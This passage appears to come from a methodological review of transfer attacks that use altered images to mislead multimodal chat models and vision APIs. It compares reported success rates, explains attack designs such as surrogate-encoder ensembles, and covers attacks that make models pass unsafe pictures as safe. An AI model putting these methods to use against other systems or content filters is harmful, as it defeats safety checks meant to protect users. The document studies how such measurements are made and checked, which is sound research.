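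A change of judge is easier to deal with than a change of service, because anyone with the saved descriptions can score them again with a new judge, even if the old service is gone. *Beyond Random Starts* used Qwen3.8-27B as the judge for its main results. That model's weights can be downloaded and kept, so another team with the descriptions and scoring prompt could run exactly the same judge years later. Li and colleagues published their prompts, so their rules can be applied to new descriptions, though not necessarily by the same version of GPT-4o.

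### Settings chosen on the services under test

M-Attack generates its images without querying the target models, but Li and colleagues did query them while developing the method. They ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, on the commercial services and used the responses to see which versions of the attack worked.

The clearest case is the step size, which limits how much each step can change a pixel. It was 0.75 for Claude 3.5 and 1 for the other services. The appendix lists results for several step sizes, and the main results for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o are the ones at 0.75 and 1, respectively. An attacker who had never queried Claude would have no reason to use a different step size for it.

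Choosing the best setting may help partly through luck, as in the earlier example of ten equally good settings, but real differences between settings can be large. When Zhao and colleagues reran M-Attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash, its ASR was 46% with a step size of 0.25, 71% with 0.5 and 87% with 1. On GPT-6 Luna, the same step sizes gave 31%, 41% and 21%, with no clear trend, and a fourth setting gave 39%. A tester who reported only the best setting for each service would make the attack look stronger on both. The gain would reflect a real difference between settings on Gemini, but it might be due to chance on GPT-6 Luna.

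The choice of surrogates can matter even more. CLIP encoders split an image into square patches, and Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of encoders with different patch sizes on three services from 2024 and 2025.

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of 32 pixels | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Patches of 14 pixels | 94% | 6% | 92% |

The 32-pixel pair misled Claude 3.7 more often than it misled Gemini, but testing only the 14-pixel pair would have suggested that Claude 3.7 was nearly immune to transfer attacks. Claude 3.5's 29% in the 2025 paper may also reflect poorly matched surrogates, as with the first Fawkes cloaks on Face++. An outsider needs Claude's responses to find out which encoders work, so every later image that the outsider calls query-free still depends on those responses.

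Zhao and colleagues partly avoided the problem. They chose their final set of surrogates on those three services, then tested it on newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose responses had played no part in the choice. They did not do the same for the step size. Their main setting, 1.275, gave their attack its highest success rates on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both of which are in the final comparison. The effect on these two services was probably small, since the attack succeeded on at least 90% of the images at every step size they tried on them.

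The test would be cleaner if the researchers chose every setting on one group of photographs and reported the result on another. Lucky choices of settings would then no longer inflate the result, but the attack would still be tuned to the service. To estimate what an attacker without any access could achieve, the researchers would have to fix the settings on local models, or on services left out of the results, before sending the first image.

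## Newer chat models, 2025–2026: what retests show

Researchers who propose a new attack usually rerun older ones for comparison, so several groups have now measured M-Attack's success rate. Their results show how much a published rate depends on who measured it, and help us judge whether newer models are harder to mislead.

### M-Attack on GPT-4o

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack and compares it with seven earlier attacks. The tests use 1,000 photographs from the 2017 contest set, paired with target photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They use the same perturbation budget (16 of 255 steps) and the same kind of similarity score as the original M-Attack test.

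| Test of M-Attack on GPT-4o | Images | Judge | Score must exceed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, March 2025 | 100 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 95% |
| Li and colleagues, March 2025 | 1,000 | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 87% |
| Li and colleagues, March 2025 | 1,000 | GPT-4o | 0.5 | 61% |
| PRAF-Attack paper, May 2026 | 1,000 | not named | 0.5 | 68.1% |
| Li and colleagues, March 2025 | 1,000 | GPT-4o | 0.7 | 40% |
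| PRAF-Attack paper, May 2026 | 1,000 | not named | 0.7 | 38.3% |
| Li and colleagues, March 2025 | 1,000 | GPT-4o | 0.9 | 6% |
| PRAF-Attack paper, May 2026 | 1,000 | not named | 0.9 | 6.4% |

Most of the spread from 95% to 6% comes from the cut-off. The two groups' results agree closely at cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9, and differ by seven points at 0.5. That gap is about three standard errors, so the choice of photographs alone is unlikely to explain it. In the 2026 test, 30% of the images scored between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 21% in 2025. A judge that tends to give 0.6 where another gives 0.5 would produce this pattern, but so might different target photographs or an update to GPT-4o.

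The groups agree much less about AnyAttack, the strongest earlier method in the 2025 paper. Li and colleagues found that 8% of its images scored above 0.5 on GPT-4o, while the 2026 rerun found 0.9%. M-Attack did about eight times as well as AnyAttack in the 2025 test and about 75 times as well in the 2026 rerun. The 2026 paper used each older method's default settings. The cause of the gap is unclear.

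### The same attacks on successive models

The May 2026 paper tested every attack on two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table gives the success rates of five attacks at a cut-off of 0.5. FOA-Attack (2025) extends M-Attack by matching image patches more finely. M-Attack-v2 is the 2026 follow-up by Zhao, Li and colleagues. MPCAttack (2026) uses a wider mix of surrogates.

| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
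|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 71.2% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 27.6% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 46.9% | 63.0% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 32.1% | 43.8% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 50.7% | 64.5% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 59.1% | 70.2% | 72.4% | 76.5% |

All five attacks did worse on the newer OpenAI and Google models and better on the newer Anthropic one. Because all five use CLIP encoders as surrogates, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated attacks would be. The PRAF-Attack paper concludes only that updating a model does not guarantee more robustness. It identifies the Claude models, which come in several sizes, only by version number. If 4.6 was a Sonnet and 4.7 an Opus, the comparison would mix a change of size with a change of version.

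Having both attacks on both models makes it possible to separate their effects. A reader who compared M-Attack's 68.1% on GPT-4o with PRAF-Attack's 60.8% on GPT-5.4 would see a small decline, but two large changes in opposite directions produce it:

$$60.8 - 68.1 = \underbrace{(23.0 - 68.1)}_{\text{new model, same attack}} + \underbrace{(60.8 - 23.0)}_{\text{new attack, same model}} = -45.1 + 37.8$$

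The split between the effects of the attack and the model depends on which change is counted first. If the attack changes first, it adds 24.4 points, and the change of model then subtracts 31.7. In either order, GPT-5.4 was much harder to mislead than GPT-4o, and the newer attack offset most of that difference.

Some of that drop may come from how OpenAI prepares uploaded images rather than from the model itself. On four open models, JPEG compression alone reduced M-Attack's average success rate from 60.7% to 40.8%, and PRAF-Attack's from 88.6% to 70.1%.

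### From 29% on Claude 3.5 to 69% on Claude 4.6

In 2025, M-Attack succeeded on 29% of images against Claude 3.5. A year later, PRAF-Attack succeeded on 69.2% against Claude 4.6. M-Attack's rate on Claude 4.6 was 44.2%, so 25 of the 40 points of increase come from using a stronger attack rather than from greater vulnerability.

The other 15 points are the gap between two M-Attack tests that differ in more than the model. Li and colleagues used 100 images, a step size of 0.75 and a cut-off of 0.3, while the rerun used 1,000 images, a step size of 1 and a cut-off of 0.5. The stricter cut-off can only have lowered the later rate, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% interval around the 29% runs from 21% to 39%. Claude 4.6 may therefore be easier to mislead with M-Attack's surrogates than Claude 3.5 was.

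An update that makes Anthropic's vision encoder more like the surrogates would raise the attack success rate, but it would not make the model weaker in general. The tests on Claude 3.7 showed that a model hardly affected by one pair of CLIP encoders can be easy to mislead with another, so the higher rate would not show how the model would fare against other surrogates. Comparing the two versions directly would require sending the same images to both, and the provider can retire the older one before anyone does this. The May 2026 paper tested GPT-4o but neither Claude 3.5 nor Gemini 2.0, the other two services in the original main comparison.

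### What the newer attacks changed

M-Attack compares the adversarial image and the target only by the final output of each surrogate encoder. PRAF-Attack also uses the encoders' intermediate layers, and works in three stages:

1. At the start of each stage, shrink the target photograph to 56, then 112, then 224 pixels across, and enlarge it again, so that the early stages contain only coarse shapes.
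2. Choose three intermediate layers. For each candidate layer, compute how the image would have to change to match the target in that layer, and prefer layers where this direction agrees with the direction that the final outputs give.
3. In the chosen layers, compare the two pictures patch by patch and pull together the 60% of patches that are already most alike.

In a test on 100 image pairs, removing the attack's choice of layers cut its success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%, while removing either of its other parts lowered the rate by at most five points. The full attack succeeded more often in this test than in the 1,000-pair test, by eight points on GPT-5.4 (69% versus 60.8%) and by six to seven points on Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. The 95% interval for 69 successes out of 100 is 59% to 77%, so sampling error could explain the difference on GPT-5.4.

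PRAF-Attack also used more surrogates than M-Attack. It used the same three CLIP encoders plus DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and the encoder of InternVL3-1B, a small open chat model. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the surrogates, the paper retested M-Attack with all five surrogates on open models.

| Open model | M-Attack, three surrogates | M-Attack, five surrogates | PRAF-Attack, five surrogates |
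|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 66.6% | 75.0% | 88.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 63.1% | 70.6% | 89.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 43.1% | 66.1% | 86.1% |

The extra surrogates account for about a third of PRAF-Attack's lead on the first two models and more than half on InternVL3-78B. InternVL3-78B is from the same family as one of the added surrogates, which probably helped the images transfer. The paper reports this control only for open models, so it's unclear how much of the 25-point gain on Claude 4.6 comes from the surrogates. MPCAttack, which uses the same five surrogates, scored 67.1% on Claude 4.6, two points below PRAF-Attack.

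Results depend on the cut-off here too, with PRAF-Attack's rate on GPT-5.4 falling from 60.8% at a cut-off of 0.5 to 40.8% at 0.6 and 3.0% at 0.9.

### The same attacks, measured by another group

*One Attack to Fool Them All*, from September 2026, offers a check on these reruns. It reruns four of the same attacks on newer models, though not on GPT-4o, with the same budget, 300 steps, 1,000 image pairs from the same two collections and a cut-off of 0.5. Its printed instructions for the judge are worded almost identically.

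| Attack | GPT-5.4, May / September | Claude 4.6, May / September | Gemini 3.1, May / September |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.0% / 29.1% | 44.2% / 42.8% | 27.9% / 38.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.6% / 35.0% | 50.7% / 50.2% | 32.1% / 48.3% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 36.9% / 46.5% | 64.5% / 76.4% | 43.8% / 66.7% |
| MPCAttack | 38.3% / 43.5% | 67.1% / 76.7% | 62.5% / 77.6% |

The September rates are higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, by up to 23 points. With 1,000 pairs on each side, sampling error rarely produces a gap of more than about four points. The order of two attacks on GPT-5.4 also changed, with MPCAttack slightly ahead of M-Attack-v2 in May and slightly behind it in September.

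The results may differ partly because the two tests used different models under similar names. In the September test, "Gemini 3.1" was the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and "Claude 4.6" was Claude Sonnet 4.6. That test used OpenRouter, which passes requests to other providers' models, whereas the May test used the providers' own APIs. If the May test used a larger Gemini 3.1 model, the widest gaps in the table would be between two different products. *One Attack to Fool Them All* warns against applying a result from one version or access point to another in the same family, and notes that the provider's updates and settings can also change the output.

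A ten-point difference between papers is therefore weak evidence that the attacks or models differ, even when the papers state the same protocol. The drops from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, 45 points for M-Attack and 32 points for PRAF-Attack, are more convincing because one group measured both models with the same image pairs.

### O-Attack and the newest models

The September paper's own method, O-Attack, uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack, so extra surrogates cannot explain its lead. It matches the adversarial image to the target over a range of late layers, and randomly switches off parts of the encoders at each step so that the image does not depend on any one of them. It also penalises disagreement. If μ is the average match with the target over all surrogates and random variations, and σ² is the variance of the match, the attack minimises

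$$-\mu + \lambda\sigma^2$$

for the target picture, and adds a similar term for written descriptions of it. An image that matches very well on one surrogate and badly on another scores worse than one that matches fairly well on all of them. This addresses the weakness of the 2016 ensemble objective, which an image could nearly satisfy while failing on one surrogate.

O-Attack succeeded on 77.2% of the images on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These rates partly reflect tuning on the services under test. The researchers tried several schedules for the random switching on six commercial models and used the best one for the main results. It averaged 81.4%, compared with 72.7% to 75.8% for the others. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the schedules seem to have been tested on different numbers of images. The other schedules have only whole-number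 rates on each model, which suggests tests on 100 images, while the best schedule's row has the same results as the 1,000-image test. PRAF-Attack's settings are less exposed to the tuning problem, since its developers compared most of them on open models.

A model's release date is a poor predictor of how well an attack will work on it. In the September test of ten recent commercial models, M-Attack's success rate ranged from 17.0% on Step 3.7 to 52.2% on GLM-4.6V. Success also depends heavily on the budget. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack succeeded on 4% of the images with a budget of 8 steps, 38% with 12 and 42.8% with 16.

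In a separate experiment, *One Attack to Fool Them All* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. If the test used 100 images, the difference could be chance, so the result is better evidence that reasoning does not protect the model than that it makes the attack stronger.

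Zhao, Li and colleagues reran M-Attack on still newer models, using the 2025 cut-off of 0.3. Even at the step size that worked best, the attack succeeded on GPT-6 Luna 41% of the time, compared with 95% on GPT-4o in 2025. At the original step size, Gemini 3.8 Flash was no harder to mislead than Gemini 2.0 had been, though the judge changed between the two tests.

### When the error rate is the clean baseline

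Accidental successes are rare when the model's description has to match an unrelated target picture, but in an untargeted test an ordinary mistake looks the same as a successful attack. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran an untargeted test on five chat models in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* and also published the results for unaltered images.

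Their attack improves on methods that average the surrogate's gradient over several random points near the current image. Independent random points give a noisy average. Niu and colleagues instead choose each new point using the gradient g at the previous one:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{t-1} + |p| \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1})$$

Here x_{t−1} is the current adversarial image and p is random noise. The noise still determines how far each pixel value moves, but the previous gradient determines whether it goes up or down. The attack averages the gradients at 20 such points before each of its ten updates. It used three ImageNet classifiers together as surrogates (ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-B), and the budget was 16 steps.

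Niu and colleagues report how often each chat model classified the images correctly. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that any photograph a model misclassified when clean was also misclassified when altered. MI-FGSM is the 2018 attack that Jia and colleagues used as a baseline on Cloud Vision.

| Chat model | Correct, unaltered | Correct, MI-FGSM | Correct, new attack | Correct answers lost to the new attack |
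|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 77.0% | 43.1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 77.3% | 37.8% | 55% |
| Gemini pro | 85.6% | 81.8% | 61.1% | 29% |
| Gemini flash | 80.9% | 76.5% | 55.7% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.3% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 41% |

GPT-4o was wrong on 22.9% of the unaltered photographs and 23.0% of the MI-FGSM images, so the attack raised its error rate by 0.1 percentage points. A paper that reported only the second figure could present it as a 23% attack success rate.

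GPT-4o mini was wrong on 22.7% of the MI-FGSM images and 16.0% of the clean photographs, so the attack added 6.7 points to its error rate. The attack affected the two models differently, even though their error rates on the MI-FGSM images alone make them look equally vulnerable.

Measuring the share of correct answers lost also changes the ranking for the new attack. Claude Sonnet had a higher error rate under attack than GPT-4o, 60.0% against 56.9%, but it made more errors before the attack. The attack removed 41% of Claude's correct answers and 44% of GPT-4o's, so Claude looks slightly more robust by this measure.

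The near-zero effect of MI-FGSM on GPT-4o is a net figure. The attack could have made 50 correct answers wrong while 49 wrong answers became right, perhaps because the model chose differently between two similar labels the second time. Per-image results would show how many answers changed in each direction. The model's errors on clean images may also include near misses, such as naming a similar dog breed.

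The results table also lists the Google and Anthropic models only as "pro", "flash" and "sonnet", without version numbers. Both companies have used these names for several generations, so a later team couldn't tell from the table which models to retest.

### Clean baselines for questions and content filters

Two further tests in *One Attack to Fool Them All* need the same correction. One used 300 photographs from VQA v2, a public set of pictures with questions and human answers. The score gives partial credit when only some people gave the same answer as the model. On unaltered photographs, GPT-5.4 scored 69.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2%. With O-Attack's images, those scores fell to 21.9% and 7.4%. GPT-5.4 lost more points (48 against 38), while Claude lost a larger share of its original score (84% against 69%). A low clean score leaves fewer points to lose, so neither comparison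 alone shows which model was easier to mislead. The scoring could explain part of the gap between the clean scores, for example if one model's answers are correct but worded differently from the human ones.

The other test is closer to a real use of these models. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures showed illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content, and counted an attack as a success if the model judged an unsafe picture safe. On average across the four categories, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before O-Attack altered them and 9.1% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7% before and 1.0% afterwards.

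By the paper's definition, the success rates are about 91% and 99%, but 24% and 34% of the unaltered pictures would also count as successes. Assuming the models still missed every picture they had missed when it was clean, the attack made them miss about 88% and 98% of the pictures they had first detected. The correction is small because the attack is so effective. An attack that lowered detection on Claude Opus 4.8 only from 65.7% to 60% would have a 40% success rate by this definition, although it would have made the model miss fewer than one in ten of the pictures it had detected before.

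### An attack with a different kind of budget

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) investigates why adversarial images often fail to transfer between chat models with different encoders. It takes the most important fifth of the image patches for each model and scores the overlap from 0 (no patches in common) to 1 (the same patches). The open chat model LLaVA and one CLIP encoder scored 0.112. Two random selections of a fifth of the patches would score about 0.111, so the encoder's important patches gave almost no information about LLaVA's.

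The overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.223 when Zhang and colleagues marked the patches most closely related to a written description of the image, so their attack concentrates the change on those patches. They report better transfer than earlier attacks of this kind on both open and commercial models. The attack is untargeted and succeeds when the answer is wrong, so its success rates cannot be compared with those of M-Attack or PRAF-Attack.

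The way it spends its budget creates another problem for comparison. M-Attack and its successors limit the change to every single pixel value, while this attack sets an average. Let ε be the average budget, r the share of it that every pixel receives, M(i, j) the relevance of the pixel at position (i, j) to the description, and R the width and height of the picture in pixels. The limit for that pixel is

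$$\varepsilon(i,j) = r\,\varepsilon + \frac{M(i,j)}{\sum_{x,y} M(x,y)}\,(1-r)\,\varepsilon R^2$$

If the average budget is 16 steps, half of it is spread evenly, and the description concerns an object that fills a tenth of the picture, the formula allows a change of 8 steps in the background and 88 on the object. This assumes that every pixel of the object is equally relevant and the rest of the picture is irrelevant. Unless a separate cap applies, an "ε of 16" would then allow changes to the object more than five times as large as the same figure allows in the M-Attack tests, and the object is where a viewer is likely to look.

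The attack is also "query-free" only in a loose sense. Zhang and colleagues call their setting zero-query because the attacker never queries the target model while optimising the image. But the method first asks a captioning model to describe the original picture, and they give GPT-4o as an example. If GPT-4o were also the target, one of its responses would have helped to make the image. Zhang and colleagues report that replacing the captioning model has a negligible effect on the results, so an attacker could avoid this overlap by using an open model instead.

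## What the cases have in common, and how results can be made comparable

The table lists the main tests. In the last column, a test counts as repeatable only if the service still offers the model that the researchers tested.

| Test and target | Images | An attack succeeds if | Who judged | Clean baseline | Noise control on the service | Version recorded | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
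| Liu and colleagues, 2016: Clarifai | 400, from 100 photographs | labels no longer fit the picture, or come close to the target | a reader, by impression | all 100 judged correct | none reported, local models only | no | no |
| Jia and colleagues, 2019: Google Cloud Vision | 100 per dataset | the top label changes | a program | 100% by definition | none reported | no | no |
| Shan and colleagues, 2020: Azure, Amazon, Face++ | 32, one person | the service fails to identify the person | the service's answer | all identified | none reported | no | no |
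| Janssen and Carton, 2021: Azure | 31, one person | the same | the service's answer | all identified | none reported | no | no |
| Mao and colleagues, 2022: four cloud services | 200 photographs per task | no accepted label passes the threshold | a program with a written mapping | measured, not subtracted | random changes, preselected on a surrogate | no | not on Google |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2022: Google Cloud Vision | 500 | the true class is missing, or the target is present | the team's grouping of similar labels | only correctly labelled photographs | none reported | no | no |
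| Liang and Xiao, 2023: Google Cloud Vision | 1,000 | the top label changes | a program | 100% by definition | none reported | no | no |
| Dong and colleagues, 2023: Bard | 100 | the main object is wrong | unnamed readers | 0% wrong, 1% refused | none reported | date of last update | no |
| Li and colleagues, 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 | 100 and 1,000 | the description resembles the target's | GPT-4o, a fifth checked by hand | weak attacks only | none reported | model name | GPT-4o, as of May 2026 |
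| PRAF-Attack paper, 2026: six chat models | 1,000 | the same, with a stricter cut-off | a model | weak attacks only | none reported | family and number | for now |
| *One Attack to Fool Them All*, 2026: ten chat models | 1,000 | the same | a model | weak attacks only | none reported | full product name | for now |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026: six chat models | 100 and 1,000 | the description resembles the target's | GPT-6.1 Sol | weak attacks only | none reported | product name | for now |

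### Faults that recur, and faults that researchers repaired

None of the twelve tests reports sending the service photographs with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. Mao and colleagues came closest, but they sent only the noisy images that had already fooled a surrogate model. Adding this control to a test with 100 photographs would take 100 more requests.

Researchers still record model versions poorly. Zhao and colleagues give a dated snapshot for OpenAI's o3, "o3-2025-04-16", but list their newer targets by product name, such as GPT-6 Astra.

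Reporting of clean baselines has improved. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), which reports the same attack as Jia and colleagues, stated that the baseline on Google Cloud Vision could not be measured. In 2022 Mao and colleagues measured it with a label mapping. Dong and colleagues reported Bard's errors on clean photographs, and Niu and colleagues did the same for five chat models in 2025.

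Scoring became more explicit over the same years. It was based on an impression in 2016, a written mapping in 2022, and printed instructions for a model judge in 2025. A hosted judge can change, however.

Samples in the main comparisons have grown from 100 images to 1,000, but the smaller tests that support them often still use 100. For example, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares eight attacks on 1,000 image pairs per target but tests its own settings on 100 pairs.

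### Which comparisons carry weight

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The probabilities that the rates estimate must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its probability accurately (measurement validity). The paper's examples are jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a chat model comply with a harmful request, but the argument applies equally to images.

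One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method generated 392 answers to each harmful request and counted a success if any of them succeeded, while the older method generated only one. A request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. When they sent ordinary harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, 83% of the requests worked at least once without any jailbreak. For the same reason, the 91% that Cai and colleagues reached on Cloud Vision after several queries per image isn't comparable to a single-attempt transfer rate.

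In the strongest comparison, the tester runs two attacks on the same images, sends the results to one service on the same day, and scores them by one rule. A lenient judge or a loose label mapping then usually raises both success rates. The 2026 comparison of eight attacks used the same image pairs for every method. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the paper's own method, IAU-FOA, succeeded on 82.1% of the pairs and M-Attack-v2 on 70.5%. That gap would be more than five standard errors even if the two sets of successes overlapped as little as the totals allow.

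The "same day" condition matters because success rates can change between runs. Zhao and colleagues report M-Attack-v2's success rate on GPT-6 Luna in several tables, each time with 100 images and apparently identical settings, and the rates are 58%, 72% and 76%. Random variation in the replies is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if every image had the same two-in-three chance of success on every run, the highest and lowest of three runs would differ by 18 points or more only about 2% of the time. The team may have regenerated the images between runs, or the service may have changed.

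The spread is wider than some of the effects the paper measures. Removing one component of the attack lowered the rate on GPT-6 Luna from 58% to 46%, but that 12-point drop would not be reliable if the two rates were measured in different weeks. A careful tester therefore alternates between the methods image by image, so that an update halfway through affects both.

If a provider offers an old and a new snapshot at once, a tester can run one attack method against both by sending identical files. This comparison is weaker than one on a single model because the judge reads replies from two models and may misjudge one model's replies more often. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But the judge accepts 76% of the true successes and 16% of the failures on one system,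 and 90% and 30% on the other, so the reported success rates average 46% and 60%. Because overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, testers have to hand-check replies from both snapshots and report separately how often the judge rejects true successes and how often it accepts failures.

Success rates from different papers can differ in the photographs, the judge, the cut-off and the service all at once. The same problem can occur within one paper. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeded on 98% of images against GPT-5 and 40% against GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-4o judged the GPT-5 replies, GPT-6.1 Sol judged the others, and the sampling settings differed too. These differences probably can't explain a gap of 58 points, and the share of images matching at least a quarter of their keywords also fell, from 89% to 51%. It is therefore credible that the attack succeeded less often against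 GPT-6 Astra, but the size of the drop is not reliable. If the gap were ten points and the rates came from two papers, even the direction would be in doubt.

### A paired comparison, worked through

Suppose method A succeeds on 29 of 100 images and method B on 23 of the same 100. Whether the six-image lead could be luck depends on which images each method succeeded on.

Only the images on which one method succeeds and the other fails carry information. If the two methods were equally good, each of these images would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of images that only A fools the service with, and c the number for B alone. The exact McNemar test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar's work gave its name, asks how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven:

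$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, p is 1. These are three ways in which the totals of 29 and 23 could come about:

| Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 6 | 0 | 71 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 9 | 3 | 68 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 29 | 23 | 48 | 0.49 |

In the second row, the methods differ on 12 images. Of the 4,096 possible results of 12 coin tosses, 299 (7.3%) have nine or more heads. Doubling this to allow for a lead in either direction gives about 15%. In the first row, all six tosses have to fall the same way, which happens about 3% of the time.

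The same two percentages can therefore be fair evidence for A or almost no evidence. A reader with only the totals has to treat the two results as coming from separate sets of photographs, which gives a p of about 0.33. For others to run the better test, a paper needs to include one line per image with a yes or no for each method.

Pairing also saves money. Suppose the true rates are 29% and 23%, and the methods disagree on 12% of photographs, as in the second row. A paired test then needs about 260 photographs to detect the difference four times out of five. Testing each method on different photographs would take about 840 per method.

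Because a chat model's replies vary, a tester may send each image several times and compare the share of successes per image. The coin-toss idea still works. The tester swaps the labels A and B at random for each image, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how often chance produces a gap at least as large as the real one. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. A paper that compares its method with seven others at the 5% level would have roughly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent and all eight methods were equally good.

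### Comparing March with September through an anchor set

When two teams test different methods months apart, paired tests don't help, but an anchor set can help a little. Each team sends the same set of clean and adversarial images along with its own, and any change in the anchor results comes from something other than the new attack.

Suppose method A scores 60% in March, and method B scores 70% on the same service in September. Over the same period, the success rate on the adversarial anchor images rises from 50% to 65%. Since the anchor images are the same, the service or the judge has probably changed.

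To estimate what A would have scored in September, a reader can multiply A's odds of success by the change in the anchors' odds:

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.50/0.50}\approx 2.79, \qquad \frac{2.79}{1+2.79}\approx 74\%$$

Adding the anchors' 15 points to A's 60% gives 75%, nearly the same answer. But this shortcut fails near the top of the scale, where a method at 90% would end up at 105%.

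So B's 70% doesn't show which attack is better. If each of the three rates in the calculation came from 100 images, A's corrected rate could lie between about 58% and 85%. With 1,000 images each, the range would be about 69% to 78%, which still includes B's score.

The other parts of the anchor set help explain the 15-point rise. If the service also makes more mistakes on the clean anchors, it may have become less accurate overall, or its labels may have changed so that the old mapping no longer fits. If the March replies to the anchors were saved, the September judge can score them again. If it accepted 58% of them where the March judge accepted 50%, for example, eight of the 15 points would come from the judge and seven from the service.

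If the March team published A's images, the September team can send them again and run the paired test. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they tested FOA-Attack with the adversarial images its developers had released. But this measures only the old images, and A's developers might make better ones by September with newer surrogates.

### Why a defence against one method breaks the correction

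The correction assumes that whatever changed affected A's images and the anchors equally. A provider can break this assumption by training its model on one kind of attack. Fawkes's developers suspected Microsoft of doing this.

Suppose the provider trains against method A in July. If the anchors all come from other methods, their success rate still rises to 65% and the correction still predicts 74% for A, although A's real rate may have dropped to 15%. If the anchors all come from A, their success rate might fall from 50% to 10%, and a reader would conclude that the service had become much harder to mislead, even if B's images worked as well as ever.

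A useful anchor set therefore needs images from several unrelated methods, and the tester should report each method's rate separately. If one rate drops sharply while the others stay steady, the single correction factor is no longer safe to use.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues pointed out that Fawkes photographs cannot be changed once a company has them, and public anchor images have the same weakness. A provider could add published anchors to its training data, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. To detect this, a team could keep half of the anchors private and watch for a gap in success rate between the two halves. A set of anchors also becomes less useful once it succeeds 0% or 100% of the time, because it can no longer show a further fall or rise. The team can then add new images, as long as it sends the old and new sets together at least once so that their results can be linked.

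None of the twelve tests in the table reports using an anchor set, so it is unknown how well such a correction would work on a real service.

### What saved responses allow

A full record of a service's responses lets anyone apply a different success rule to an old test. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) did this for jailbreaks, applying eight ways of judging harm to the same set of replies from two open models. The choice of judge and cut-off changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

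Saved responses would fix several of the comparisons in the table above. With Liang and Xiao's complete label lists, a reader could score their 1,000 photographs by Zhu and colleagues' stricter rule. Mao and colleagues saved the services' responses and published their results with their code. Replies from chat models can also be rescored. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a second set of keywords for 100 target photographs that already had keywords written by people. The two sets led to the same decision for 87% to 93% of images, depending on the cut-off, though some overall rates differed by up to nine points.

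Others can run only the analyses that the archived data supports. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) studies whether outsiders can identify the model behind an API from its token counts. It published call logs that others can replay to recompute the scores, but the public version omits the generated text. Readers can therefore check the token counts but cannot apply a scoring rule that needs the replies. Similarly, a transfer test that publishes only "success" or "failure" for each image provides enough data for the paired test above, but not for rescoring.

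For each request, a transfer test would ideally save:

- the exact image file as sent, plus the clean original
- the question and every setting
- the date, time and model name that the service returned
- the complete response, including scores and refusals
- the judge's name, instructions and verdict

An archive can't replace access to the service. Cloud Vision drops labels below its own confidence limit, and nobody can recover them later. An archive also can't show how the old model would have responded to another question, a second request with the same image, a new attack, or a noise control that nobody ran. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their study of jailbreaks because the logged data were not enough to answer their questions, and they could do this because the models were open.

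### Open models as a fixed reference
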